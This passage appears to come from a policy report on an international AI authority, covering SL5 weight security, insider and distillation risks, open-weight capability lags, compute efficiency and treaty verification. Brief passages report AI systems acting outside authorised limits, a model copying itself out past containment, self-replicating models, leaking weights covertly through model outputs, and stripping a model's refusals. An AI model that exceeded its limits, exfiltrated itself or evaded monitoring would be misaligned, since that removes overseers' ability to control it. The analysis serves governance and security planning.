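At SL3 a developer keeps the weights in a few places and lets employees work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At SL5 the developer keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except when using them to serve customers, and nobody goes near the machines unsupervised. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

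The experts agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some wanted to cut access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others called unnecessary or impractical.

A group of engineers and security specialists has since begun to work out SL5 in detail. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attack on the scale of 1,000 experts working for several years with up to $1 billion. Their draft puts the weights in an enclave, a closed part of the network inside a single building, with a deliberately slow connection to the rest. Any data beyond what the connection allows has to be carried out on an encrypted drive. If the connection carried one megabit a second, a thief who controlled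 all of it would need 74 days to send out an 800-gigabyte model.

Developers are some way from this. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, with some much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3 a year later, with a few SL4 measures at Anthropic. Both are outsiders' estimates, because the companies do not publish a rating. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also recounts that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most sensitive model, on the day of its limited release. The group used the model and is not known to have copied the weights, but it got in without a state's resources.

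The companies have tried to move faster since then. In May 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main work processes on such a network and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but the prototype lacked matching physical security. In August, OpenAI announced stronger encryption and tighter network access for its most capable models. It had to leave a significant number of jobs paused until it could move them to the new environments. The group behind the draft standard wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

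The authority would need SL5 from the day it received its first model. States would have no legal way to own a system above the line, so the authority's data centre would become a top target for every capable intelligence service. A state could also have secretly stolen a model's weights before the treaty if the company holding them had protected them only at SL3.

### Methods, chips and staff

The training code and the ideas behind it are harder to protect than the weights. A thief has to move hundreds of gigabytes to steal a large model, but an engineer can remember an important training method or explain it in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways such knowledge can leak. The experts consulted for the paper thought even weak attackers could exploit careless talk and other human failings.

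A state that stole a year's worth of the authority's methods could get about three times as much out of the compute it was allowed, without breaking any limit on training compute. This estimate assumes the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite.

The main defence is to divide the work so that few people know all of it. At the highest levels, staff would also work in shielded rooms, undergo government-style vetting, and accept limits on travel and on whom they talk to. These rules would slow research and make recruiting harder. Thiergart doubts that leading engineers would move to the desert to live beside a data centre, and the draft standard allows for city offices connected to the site by encrypted lines. The standard leaves open whether these lines can withstand attack by a determined state.

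Chips are too bulky to smuggle out in a pocket, so the danger is that someone tampers with them before they arrive. The authority would have to check its suppliers, test the parts, and use chips that keep the weights encrypted until they are needed for a calculation. Thiergart and colleagues write that current products fall short, partly because their makers do not try to defend against someone who attacks the chip itself. Chip designers take years to develop new security features, so the authority would have to order them long before it needed them.

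An international staff makes security harder. Thiergart reported that an extremely high proportion of technical staff at American laboratories were already foreign citizens, and that the government's security clearances were too slow for them. She also described a Chinese engineer at Google who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. Nationality is a poor guide to who will steal, and these companies could not work without their foreign staff. The authority, however, could not easily check anyone it employed. To vet a Chinese researcher properly, it would need records that only the Chinese government has, and the other members would have to trust what that government sent. A researcher with parents in Moscow or Shenzhen might also come under pressure that no background check could predict.

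A multinational company has leaked a dangerous technology before. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the uranium enrichment company of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. His employer asked him to translate German centrifuge designs, and he took what he learned home to Pakistan, which used it to make a bomb. Khan was not from any of Urenco's three member states. The authority would employ people from all the leading powers, and some of them would have authorized access to the technology.

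According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), only a government can provide SL5, because it requires secure sites and a counterintelligence service to find foreign agents. The authority would have no such service and would have to borrow one from its members, who would also be the most likely to spy on it. A member might also keep its best defensive techniques to itself. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme to develop this kind of security, and the US government might not want to show Chinese engineers the results after paying for them.

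The authority could use some of this distrust to protect the weights. The draft standard requires two people to approve any critical operation on them, and the authority could insist that the two come from rival states, so that one government's agent could do little alone. This would protect the methods much less than the weights, because both people would still learn whatever the job required.

The authority would also need to watch its senior officials, including its director. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends security against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

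Developers' own systems acted outside their authorised limits in 2026, including OpenAI's (Fortune, 2026), so the authority would have to contain its systems as well as protect them from theft. Many measures help with both. A slow connection, for example, hinders both a thief and a model that tries to copy itself out. But the draft standard does not yet include any measures designed specifically for a misbehaving model, and Thiergart thinks no design could contain a superintelligence indefinitely.

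### What members and other users could take away

The authority could give members three kinds of access. It could run the system itself and hand over results, such as a list of candidate drugs. It could let members send questions through an online interface, which is how closed models are accessed, according to RUSI (2026), a British defence institute. Or it could give members the weights, but then it would no longer be the only holder.

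An interface protects the weights but does not prevent distillation, so Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the things to guard. The authority might limit how many questions each account could ask, as RAND recommends for SL3 and above. But if the limit were ten questions a day, an intelligence service with 1,000 accounts in the names of clinics, universities and small firms could collect 3.65 million answers a year without breaking the rule.

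The authority would also find it hard to know who its users were. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic paid about 50,000 people through outside vendors to try its models and judge the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on these chats. Anthropic left the vetting to the vendors, many of whom could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. Each person averaged about 2,700 exchanges, so nobody would have stood out just by using the models a lot. The authority might have to serve far more people in well over a hundred countries, with each country's government vouching for its own users.

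If a defence ministry asked the authority's model to check a war plan, members of the authority's staff from a rival country might be able to read it. Encryption could hide the question from them, but it would also stop them from seeing whether somebody was asking for help with a pathogen. Armies would probably send only questions they did not mind sharing, which would make the service much less valuable to them than a model of their own.

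### The country around the data centre

Every data centre is in a country whose government can send police, cut the power, refuse visas to the staff or order the operator to stop serving foreigners. An order of that last kind made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on a Tuesday, according to Chow (2026), *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. The Commerce Department issued its order that Friday, 12 June. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Officials worried about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding flaws in software.

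The company replied that the problem was narrow and that it had received no detailed written case for the order. It also called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). According to National Law Review, this was the first known time the United States had used its export controls against a particular leading AI model.

An authority with its data centre in the United States would be exposed to the same kind of order. Nearly all its users and much of its staff would be foreign nationals. The American government could lock out everyone but Americans three days after the authority released a new system, even if the government's reasons were sincere.

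A treaty could give the site legal immunity, like that of the United Nations headquarters in New York, but immunity helps only while the host country respects it. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who was due to address the General Assembly, and the Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. The authority could not move tens of thousands of chips and their power supply in a few weeks, though it could send the weights abroad if it had another site ready to run them.

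A small, neutral host such as Singapore would have less reason to interfere than the United States or China, but it would still depend on others for chips. Abecassis and colleagues note that a project of this kind would in practice use American ones. The United States could therefore slow the authority down even without officials in Singapore. Abecassis and colleagues advise their partnership to avoid renting computing power in non-member countries or from foreign owners, who might cut it off or interfere with the models. That advice is harder to follow when the main supplier of chips is also a member.

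Running the model at several sites would protect it better against interference. If the United States, China and Switzerland each had a data centre with a full copy of the model, none of them could stop the service alone. But thieves would have three places to attack, and each host could seize a complete copy by force. The authority could instead keep part of the weights in each country, so that no host had a working model. Data would then have to cross borders for every word of an answer, which would be slow, and any one host could stop the whole system. The draft SL5 standard keeps each enclave in one building partly because long connections are hard to defend.

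The authority could encrypt stored copies and split the key among several members, so that a host that seized a drive would get nothing useful. A running model is more exposed, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. OpenAI promises security built into the hardware and strong cryptography in its partnerships with other countries, but a host state that turned hostile could take the chips to a laboratory and try to break these protections undisturbed.

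### Holding to withhold, to use or to share

The security the authority needs depends on why it holds a system. If it only wants to prevent anyone from using a model, it doesn't need fast connections or a large staff. It could store the weights on a few disconnected drives or delete them. But if it deleted them, no one could study the model, and it would still have to protect the training methods, because a state that had those could build something similar.

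If the authority wants to use a model for its own research or to find flaws in power grids, people have to run it every day. It can still keep the model on an isolated network and have staff check each result before it leaves. The draft SL5 standard is meant for a similar case, a laboratory that uses its best models mainly for its own research. Staff would also have to check what comes in, since training data could contain hidden examples meant to corrupt the model. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet reliably detect such examples when a skilled attacker has made them.

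Sharing only the results would add little risk, because a list of candidate drugs reveals little about the model that produced it. Sharing access would add more, because a connection fast enough to serve many users could also be used to steal the model. One megabit a second is enough for about 600 people to read answers at once, assuming plain text at 50 tokens a second each. Serving six million people at once would take about 10 gigabits a second, and a thief who got control of that connection could send out the example model in eleven minutes. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether bandwidth limits work and whether ordinary users could tolerate them.

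Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer at SL5 could keep serving a model at all. The authority might therefore keep its strongest system isolated and offer members an older or smaller one through an interface. Thieves and distillers could then get only the weaker model from the public service. But a state would have less reason to give up its own best systems if the service it received in return was hardly better than the systems it could legally run itself.

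## How fast capabilities spread to weaker systems

States would keep improving their weaker systems, so the authority's lead might not last. In 2026, developers who publish their models' weights have usually matched the best commercial models within two to seven months. These lags occur in an open market where anyone can use the leading models and nobody limits training. A two-tier arrangement would change both conditions, but the lags are still the best available measurements of how fast AI capabilities spread.

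### Six routes into the lower tier

Capabilities spread fastest when someone copies a model's weights. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a cluster of only a few. A thief who got past the authority's defences could catch up with it within days.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is slower and gives the imitator less. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese laboratories are widely believed to have made much of their recent progress this way, though several of them deny it. The imitator can learn only from the answers the stronger model gives. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, did much worse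 than the leading American models when British and American government institutes tested its hacking skills. That would make sense, because American companies block many questions about attacks, which would leave an imitator few good answers to copy.

Barnett notes that the leading AI companies still publish research on distributed training, which splits one training run across many separate sites. A state that wanted to train a large model in several small data centres could start from those papers.

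Other researchers can also rediscover a secret method, especially once they know that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that the open-weight reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, which is the time since o1-preview's release. OpenAI has said that DeepSeek used distillation, so nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much its researchers worked out for themselves.

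Cheaper chips let more people afford large training runs. Barnett reports that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, although most are still in American data centres. Governments can slow this spread by restricting access to chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the American government has tightened its rules on data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it cannot get enough chips. DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

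The last route needs no new model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes tests by Lyptus Research, which measured how long a hacking task a model can manage, based on the time a human would take. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours when it could use two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus found that this length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, using five times as many tokens gave about the same gain as ten months of progress. A state with an old model and plenty of chips could therefore partly catch up by running the model for longer.

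### How far behind the open models are

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day, they took the best open-weight model released by then and found the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind had not been significantly better than it. On average, that date was four months earlier.

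Because the scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson tested for significance by recalculating the index many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. This rule is generous, and the average lag would have been six months if they had required the open model's main score to be higher. An earlier Epoch AI study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found an average of three months, so the gap does not seem to be closing on this measure.

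Raschka measured something slightly different. He took the day on which each open model's weights came out and counted back to the first day on which a commercial model had reached the same score on an index from Artificial Analysis. Several leading open models were two to six months behind at launch:

| Open-weight model | Days behind at launch |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
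| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

An open model's lag is shortest at launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had appeared. An average over every day, like Epoch AI's, includes this added lag.

#### Lags in hacking

Hacking is one of the abilities an authority would most want to keep out of the lower tier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models and found them four to seven months behind the frontier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026).

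One of the two kinds of test AISI used was a set of 70 short security tasks, ranging from problems for people with little security experience to problems for experts, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best commercial models of February 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models at release. The open models may be worse at sustaining a long attack than at solving a single problem, although AISI treats this evidence as weaker because it has few simulated networks. The networks also had no active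 defenders, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-guarded company.

In 2025, AISI had found that open models were six to ten months behind, so the gap has narrowed in hacking. The open models were also much cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though extra attempts help little if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

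Other measurements show a similar lag. Lyptus put open models 5.7 months behind in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a hacking-only version of Epoch AI's index and finds that GLM-5.3 matches the best commercial models from six to seven months earlier. Outside hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

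#### Why the true gap may be larger

Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models*, a post by the makers of a private test called WeirdML, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that is right, the gap would be nearer eight months than Epoch AI's four. But the post also suggests that private tests may underrate Chinese models, because testers often keep their questions secret by renting the model from a company other than its developer, and that company may run it badly.

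All these studies also compare open models only with commercial models that outsiders can use. Including the unreleased models that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI described to Mills would make the gap larger. An international authority would most want to control those unreleased models, so the lag that matters to it is probably longer than any of these figures. Nobody outside the companies can measure that lag.

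Most states are much further behind than the Chinese companies. Scher and colleagues guess that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States alone stopped AI development. They think the next developer would probably need a couple of years if both countries stopped. An authority with both countries' cooperation would therefore start with a longer lead over everyone else than the open-weight figures suggest.

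### How quickly a given ability gets cheaper

A lag in months measures how quickly followers catch up when they can train models as large as they like. If their training compute were limited, their progress would depend more on algorithmic efficiency.

Barnett reports estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. The lowest comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell a little under threefold a year. A newer estimate is about sixfold. The estimates from 16 to 60 are for catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute falls for something another developer has already done.

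It makes sense that catching up is faster, because a follower knows the goal is reachable, can read what the leader has published, and can train on answers from the leader's model. In Epoch AI's data, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Three months later DeepSeek published a new version of R1 that had the same score on Epoch AI's index and took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about an eighth as much.

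That case doesn't give a reliable yearly rate, because companies differ in how well they use their chips at any given time. Part of the difference between two models therefore doesn't reflect progress over time. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for xAI's Grok 4 is more than seven times its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month later and scores higher. Both estimates are speculative, and the debate about efficiency relies partly on such numbers.

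### A worked example

Take an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training today, and suppose states may train with up to 10²⁴, the upper limit in two of the draft treaties. If the compute needed falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it is 10²⁶ / *g*ᵗ. It reaches 10²⁴ when *g*ᵗ = 100, which gives

*t* = ln(100) / ln(*g*).

The table also includes a stricter case from Scher and colleagues, who would let people keep up to sixteen H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored data centres. Sixteen such chips can do about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year.

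| Yearly gain in efficiency (*g*) | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until sixteen unmonitored chips could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP also reduces the number of chips a developer needs. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed does about 10²¹ operations in a month, so finishing in a month would take about 100,000 chips for 10²⁶ FLOP and about 1,000 for 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, which puts the cost of the chips at about $3 billion for the larger run and $30 million for the smaller. Few countries could spend $3 billion on a single project, but many universities could find $30 million.

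These gains also shorten the time needed for breakout. A state with 1,000 hidden chips would need about 100 months for the original run, which leaves others plenty of time to notice. After two years of threefold annual gains, it would need 11 months, or 12 days if the annual gains were sixteenfold.

The example assumes that efficiency grows at a steady rate and that developers in the lower tier learn of every improvement. It also assumes that methods found on very large runs work as well on small ones, which is often untrue, and that the ability requires no minimum amount of training. If any of these assumptions fails, the required compute takes longer to fall. An ability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would also take longer to reach the limit, by 2.1 years at threefold gains and about seven months at sixtyfold gains.

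However, the example leaves out what a state could gain by running a finished model for longer, as Lyptus did, or by starting from a published model already above the limit.

### Why the lower tier might stay behind

Better methods also help the leader, as Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They distinguish an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets each developer get more from the compute it has. Developers with the most compute should therefore keep discovering new abilities first, even while older abilities spread.

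If methods become ten times as efficient, a state limited to 10²⁴ FLOP can build what used to need 10²⁵, and the authority, with 10²⁶, can build what would have needed 10²⁷. The authority still has a hundred times as much effective compute, so the state is still ln(100)/ln(*g*) years behind, where *g* is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. The lag is 4.2 years if efficiency improves threefold a year and 13 months if it improves sixtyfold. Even 13 months is longer than most of the lags measured in 2026.

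The performance effect preserves the authority's lead only if the authority keeps building stronger systems. MAGIC, for example, would pause whenever it could not prove its current model safe. Its lead would shrink during the pause, and at threefold gains, states that stayed within their limit would catch up in about four years. To keep its lead without building stronger systems, an authority would have to slow progress in the lower tier.

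#### Taking away the model to copy

A two-tier arrangement might itself slow the lower tier. Open-weight developers in 2026 can buy access to the best commercial models, study what they do and train on their answers. If the authority kept its systems isolated, developers could do none of this. The catch-up estimates of 16 to 60 would then be too high for the lower tier, and the estimates of three or six might be more accurate.

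Recent events give this reply some support. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open models were three to six months behind, and reports that the lag might now grow to nine months because of tighter rules on renting chips and American companies' efforts to stop distillation. These companies have begun to hide how their models reason, which deprives imitators of some of the most useful material.

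The nine-month figure, however, is a forecast from the trade press, and it does not separate the effects of distillation and chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag in Raschka's list even though it came out after the companies had begun to tighten their defences. Its developer probably did most of the training before then, so models released in 2027 will be a better test of those defences.

If the authority let members query its models, some distillation would resume. Competitors could also keep drawing on what they had seen of systems that companies published or sold before the treaty.

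#### Slowing research

States could also agree to restrict research into better methods, as Scher and colleagues propose. By the formula, if restrictions cut the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to 1.7-fold, the ability in the example would take 8.7 years to reach the limit instead of 4.2. *A Narrow Path* would forbid superintelligence for twenty years. For the limit to hold that long, efficiency could grow by no more than 26 percent a year.

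Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. He sees one advantage: few people can make important advances in AI, so a government that recruited the best of them for a secret project might attract attention. This advantage would disappear if AI systems learned to do the research. A state could then use copies of a model in place of the scientists it lacked, and rules about what human researchers may work on would matter much less.

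Restricting research would also make ordinary users, such as hospitals and small companies, wait longer for affordable harmless systems, because the methods that make dangerous systems cheaper make harmless ones cheaper too. Barnett would limit the restrictions to research that increases general ability, but a better way to train a medical model may be a better way to train any model.

### How the option to restrain AI disappears

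In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that major governments might one day decide to stop AI development and asks what could make stopping impossible before they decide. He has in mind the plan he drew up with Scher and others.

He lists fifteen ways to lose the option and sorts them by whether governments could undo the damage:

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
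|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI that need less training; building a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing models that can survive and copy themselves without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or of new production; distributed training; failed research limits; dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power |
| Reversible | Ways around chip monitoring; the influence of AI companies; refusal to allow inspection; lack of enforcement |

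Most of the political obstacles are in the easier rows of the table. A government that refuses inspectors this year can accept them later, but it can't make people forget a better algorithm they learned in the meantime. Waiting for governments to become more willing therefore makes control harder, even if they eventually do.

Some of these developments lead to others. If research limits fail, algorithms improve. Better algorithms may let someone build a dangerous model with permitted compute, and that model may leak. A model that can do AI research makes the remaining limits on research even harder to enforce.

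Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. He would try to prevent anyone from training such a model, because restricting it is much harder once it exists. Inspectors can look for the thousands of chips that training requires, but to stop people from running a trained model, they would have to find every small cluster that could run a copy. Training also leaves copies on many machines, and nobody can prove that all of them have been deleted.

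This is a serious objection to a two-tier arrangement, although Barnett is writing about a halt for everyone. The authority would exist to hold models that states consider too dangerous to hold themselves. Many of those would be catastrophically dangerous by Barnett's definition, so the authority would itself cause one of the developments he thinks are almost impossible to reverse. Supporters of an authority can reply that companies are likely to build such models anyway, and that one guarded copy is better than several. That reply is strongest if the dangerous models already exist when the treaty takes effect. If they don't, a halt would avoid a risk that the authority would create.

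Barnett also argues that nobody will recognise the point of no return. Researchers do not know how many untracked chips would be too many, and they cannot tell before training a model what it will be able to do. He therefore wants governments to track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places and watch AI abilities closely now, before they decide whether to call a halt. These steps are fairly cheap and would help a two-tier arrangement as much as they would help a halt.

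The paper's ratings of what governments could reverse are Barnett's judgments, not measurements, and his institute has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Some of the trends he relies on are easier to check. Chips are spreading, and companies publish research on distributed training. Whether these trends will make restraint impossible or only expensive depends heavily on the efficiency estimates, which differ by a factor of twenty.

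### Whether staying ahead is enough

Being ahead might be enough for the authority to discourage a government that hoped to dominate others with AI. It would help much less against someone who wanted to spread a disease or break into a hospital's computers. Such an attacker needs only a system good enough for the job, and the attack can succeed even if the authority has a better one.

Open models may already have reached that point in parts of hacking. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, which Zhipu AI had released in August. On a test based on real flaws in Google's Chrome browser, the model built complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one of the two models that AISI had singled out in April for an unusually large jump in ability, succeeded in 56. On this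 test, the gap had almost closed in about four months, faster than Barry's broader index suggests.

A smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and at a cost of $20.40. Anthropic's researchers also found that they could weaken the model's refusals while preserving most of its other abilities. Anthropic sells competing models and has an interest in presenting open weights as dangerous, but there is also an independent test of the same model. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used it on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned these fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

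The best answer to such cases is that a lead gives defenders time. AISI describes the lag between open and commercial models as time for people with the strongest systems to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. An authority could do this for the whole world. If it stayed four years ahead, it could search most widely used software for flaws long before anyone below the line could exploit them.

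Lee's experiment shows a limit to that answer. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, so an authority that published fixes for thousands of programs would also help attackers find the flaws in them. Users would remain vulnerable until they installed the updates, which often takes hospitals and factories months. The authority could reduce the danger by keeping each fix secret until the update was ready, but it could not make anyone install the update.

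Biological threats would leave even less time to prepare. The first Covid vaccines won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and much of the world waited far longer for doses. If a model that could help an amateur make a new pathogen were four to seven months ahead of the open models, that lead would be too short to develop a vaccine and give it to everyone. The authority would need a lead of several years, or it would have to keep the ability out of the lower tier. The second option would mean lowering the compute limit each year by as much as methods had improved. If methods improved threefold each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall below 10²² within five years, and by then it would restrict training runs that sixteen chips can finish in a week.

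## Checking that states stay below the line

Inspectors would have to find out where a state's AI chips are, what its declared data centres run, whether it is hiding a large data centre, and whether it has stopped forbidden research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a government planning to cheat will choose whichever check it is most likely to get past. Perfect records of declared chips would add little if inspectors had no good way to find hidden ones.

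Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and described six largely independent ways to check on a state, which they call layers. Three use technology: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle detect any violation, so a state would have to evade all six to hide one. States could start using the layers that rely on people fairly soon, but engineers have yet to build much of the technology or test it properly against attacks.

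The six layers are meant to catch large violations, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Two thousand H100 chips would do about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, four times the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in two of the draft treaties. A treaty with that limit would need checks that can detect smaller violations.

States also have secrets to protect. If inspectors from a rival country could read a company's weights and training code, they could steal both. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal scheme as one that proves a state is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe.

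### Inside a declared data centre

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 100,000 H100s and says that they only run finished models for customers.

#### Counting the chips

The first step needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who visit the site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The inspectors could check a random sample against the site's own list instead of looking at every chip. If a fraction *p* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *k* includes at least one of them is

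1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If the state had secretly moved 500 of its 100,000 chips, *p* would be 0.005, and a sample of 600 would have a 95 percent chance of revealing it.

Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. Inspectors would not have to enter the building, but they would have to trust that nobody had extracted the secret key each chip uses to sign its answers. Anyone with that key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

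Such security features have a poor record. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

#### Recording the traffic

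Counting every chip doesn't reveal what the chips are doing. In April 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, some of them at the Oxford Hardware AI Governance Lab, proposed recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device that would sit on every cable to the outside world. For each batch of data, it would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the data's contents.

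Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would store the data. The inspectors could later pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had changed its records in the meantime, the data would not match the hash.

The design doesn't require either side to trust the other's electronics. Passive glass splitters would give each side a copy of the light signals sent by the other side's equipment. The operator could then confirm that only hashes reached the inspectors, and the inspectors could confirm that the hashes were correct. The device would also standardize the format and timing of the traffic so that nobody could use them to send hidden messages.

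Cankaya and colleagues describe a device meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of forbidden work, but it would not prevent the work itself. This is a serious limit for a two-tier treaty, because an army could train a forbidden model, keep it in the building and send out only short answers. Catching this would require more recording devices, placed on the cables between the chips. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* suggests making such devices simple enough to inspect physically and leaving the complicated analysis to a separate facility.

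The scheme has two other weaknesses. It works only if guards and physical checks block every other way of getting data out of the building, such as a radio or a drive in somebody's bag. An operator might also hide information in a model's ordinary answers, because the same question can produce slightly different answers on different runs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, a very large data centre could leak a whole model this way in under three days. Making the answers exactly reproducible would fix this, and DeepSeek has already published software that does much of this for a commercial model.

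Nobody has yet demonstrated the device in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. That version could be as small as one server, so specialists would still have to test the design against attacks and scale it up before a state relied on it.

#### Re-running a sample

An operator could keep accurate records of its traffic and still lie about which model produced it. Inspectors would therefore rerun some of the recorded questions on the declared model and compare the answers with those on record. By the same sampling formula, if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the data centre's traffic.

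Inspectors could check declared training in a similar way. The operator would save the weights at intervals, and the inspectors would repeat a randomly chosen stretch of training to see whether it produced the next saved copy. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fake a record of training it never did. Researchers have proposed tests to catch this but still need to develop them.

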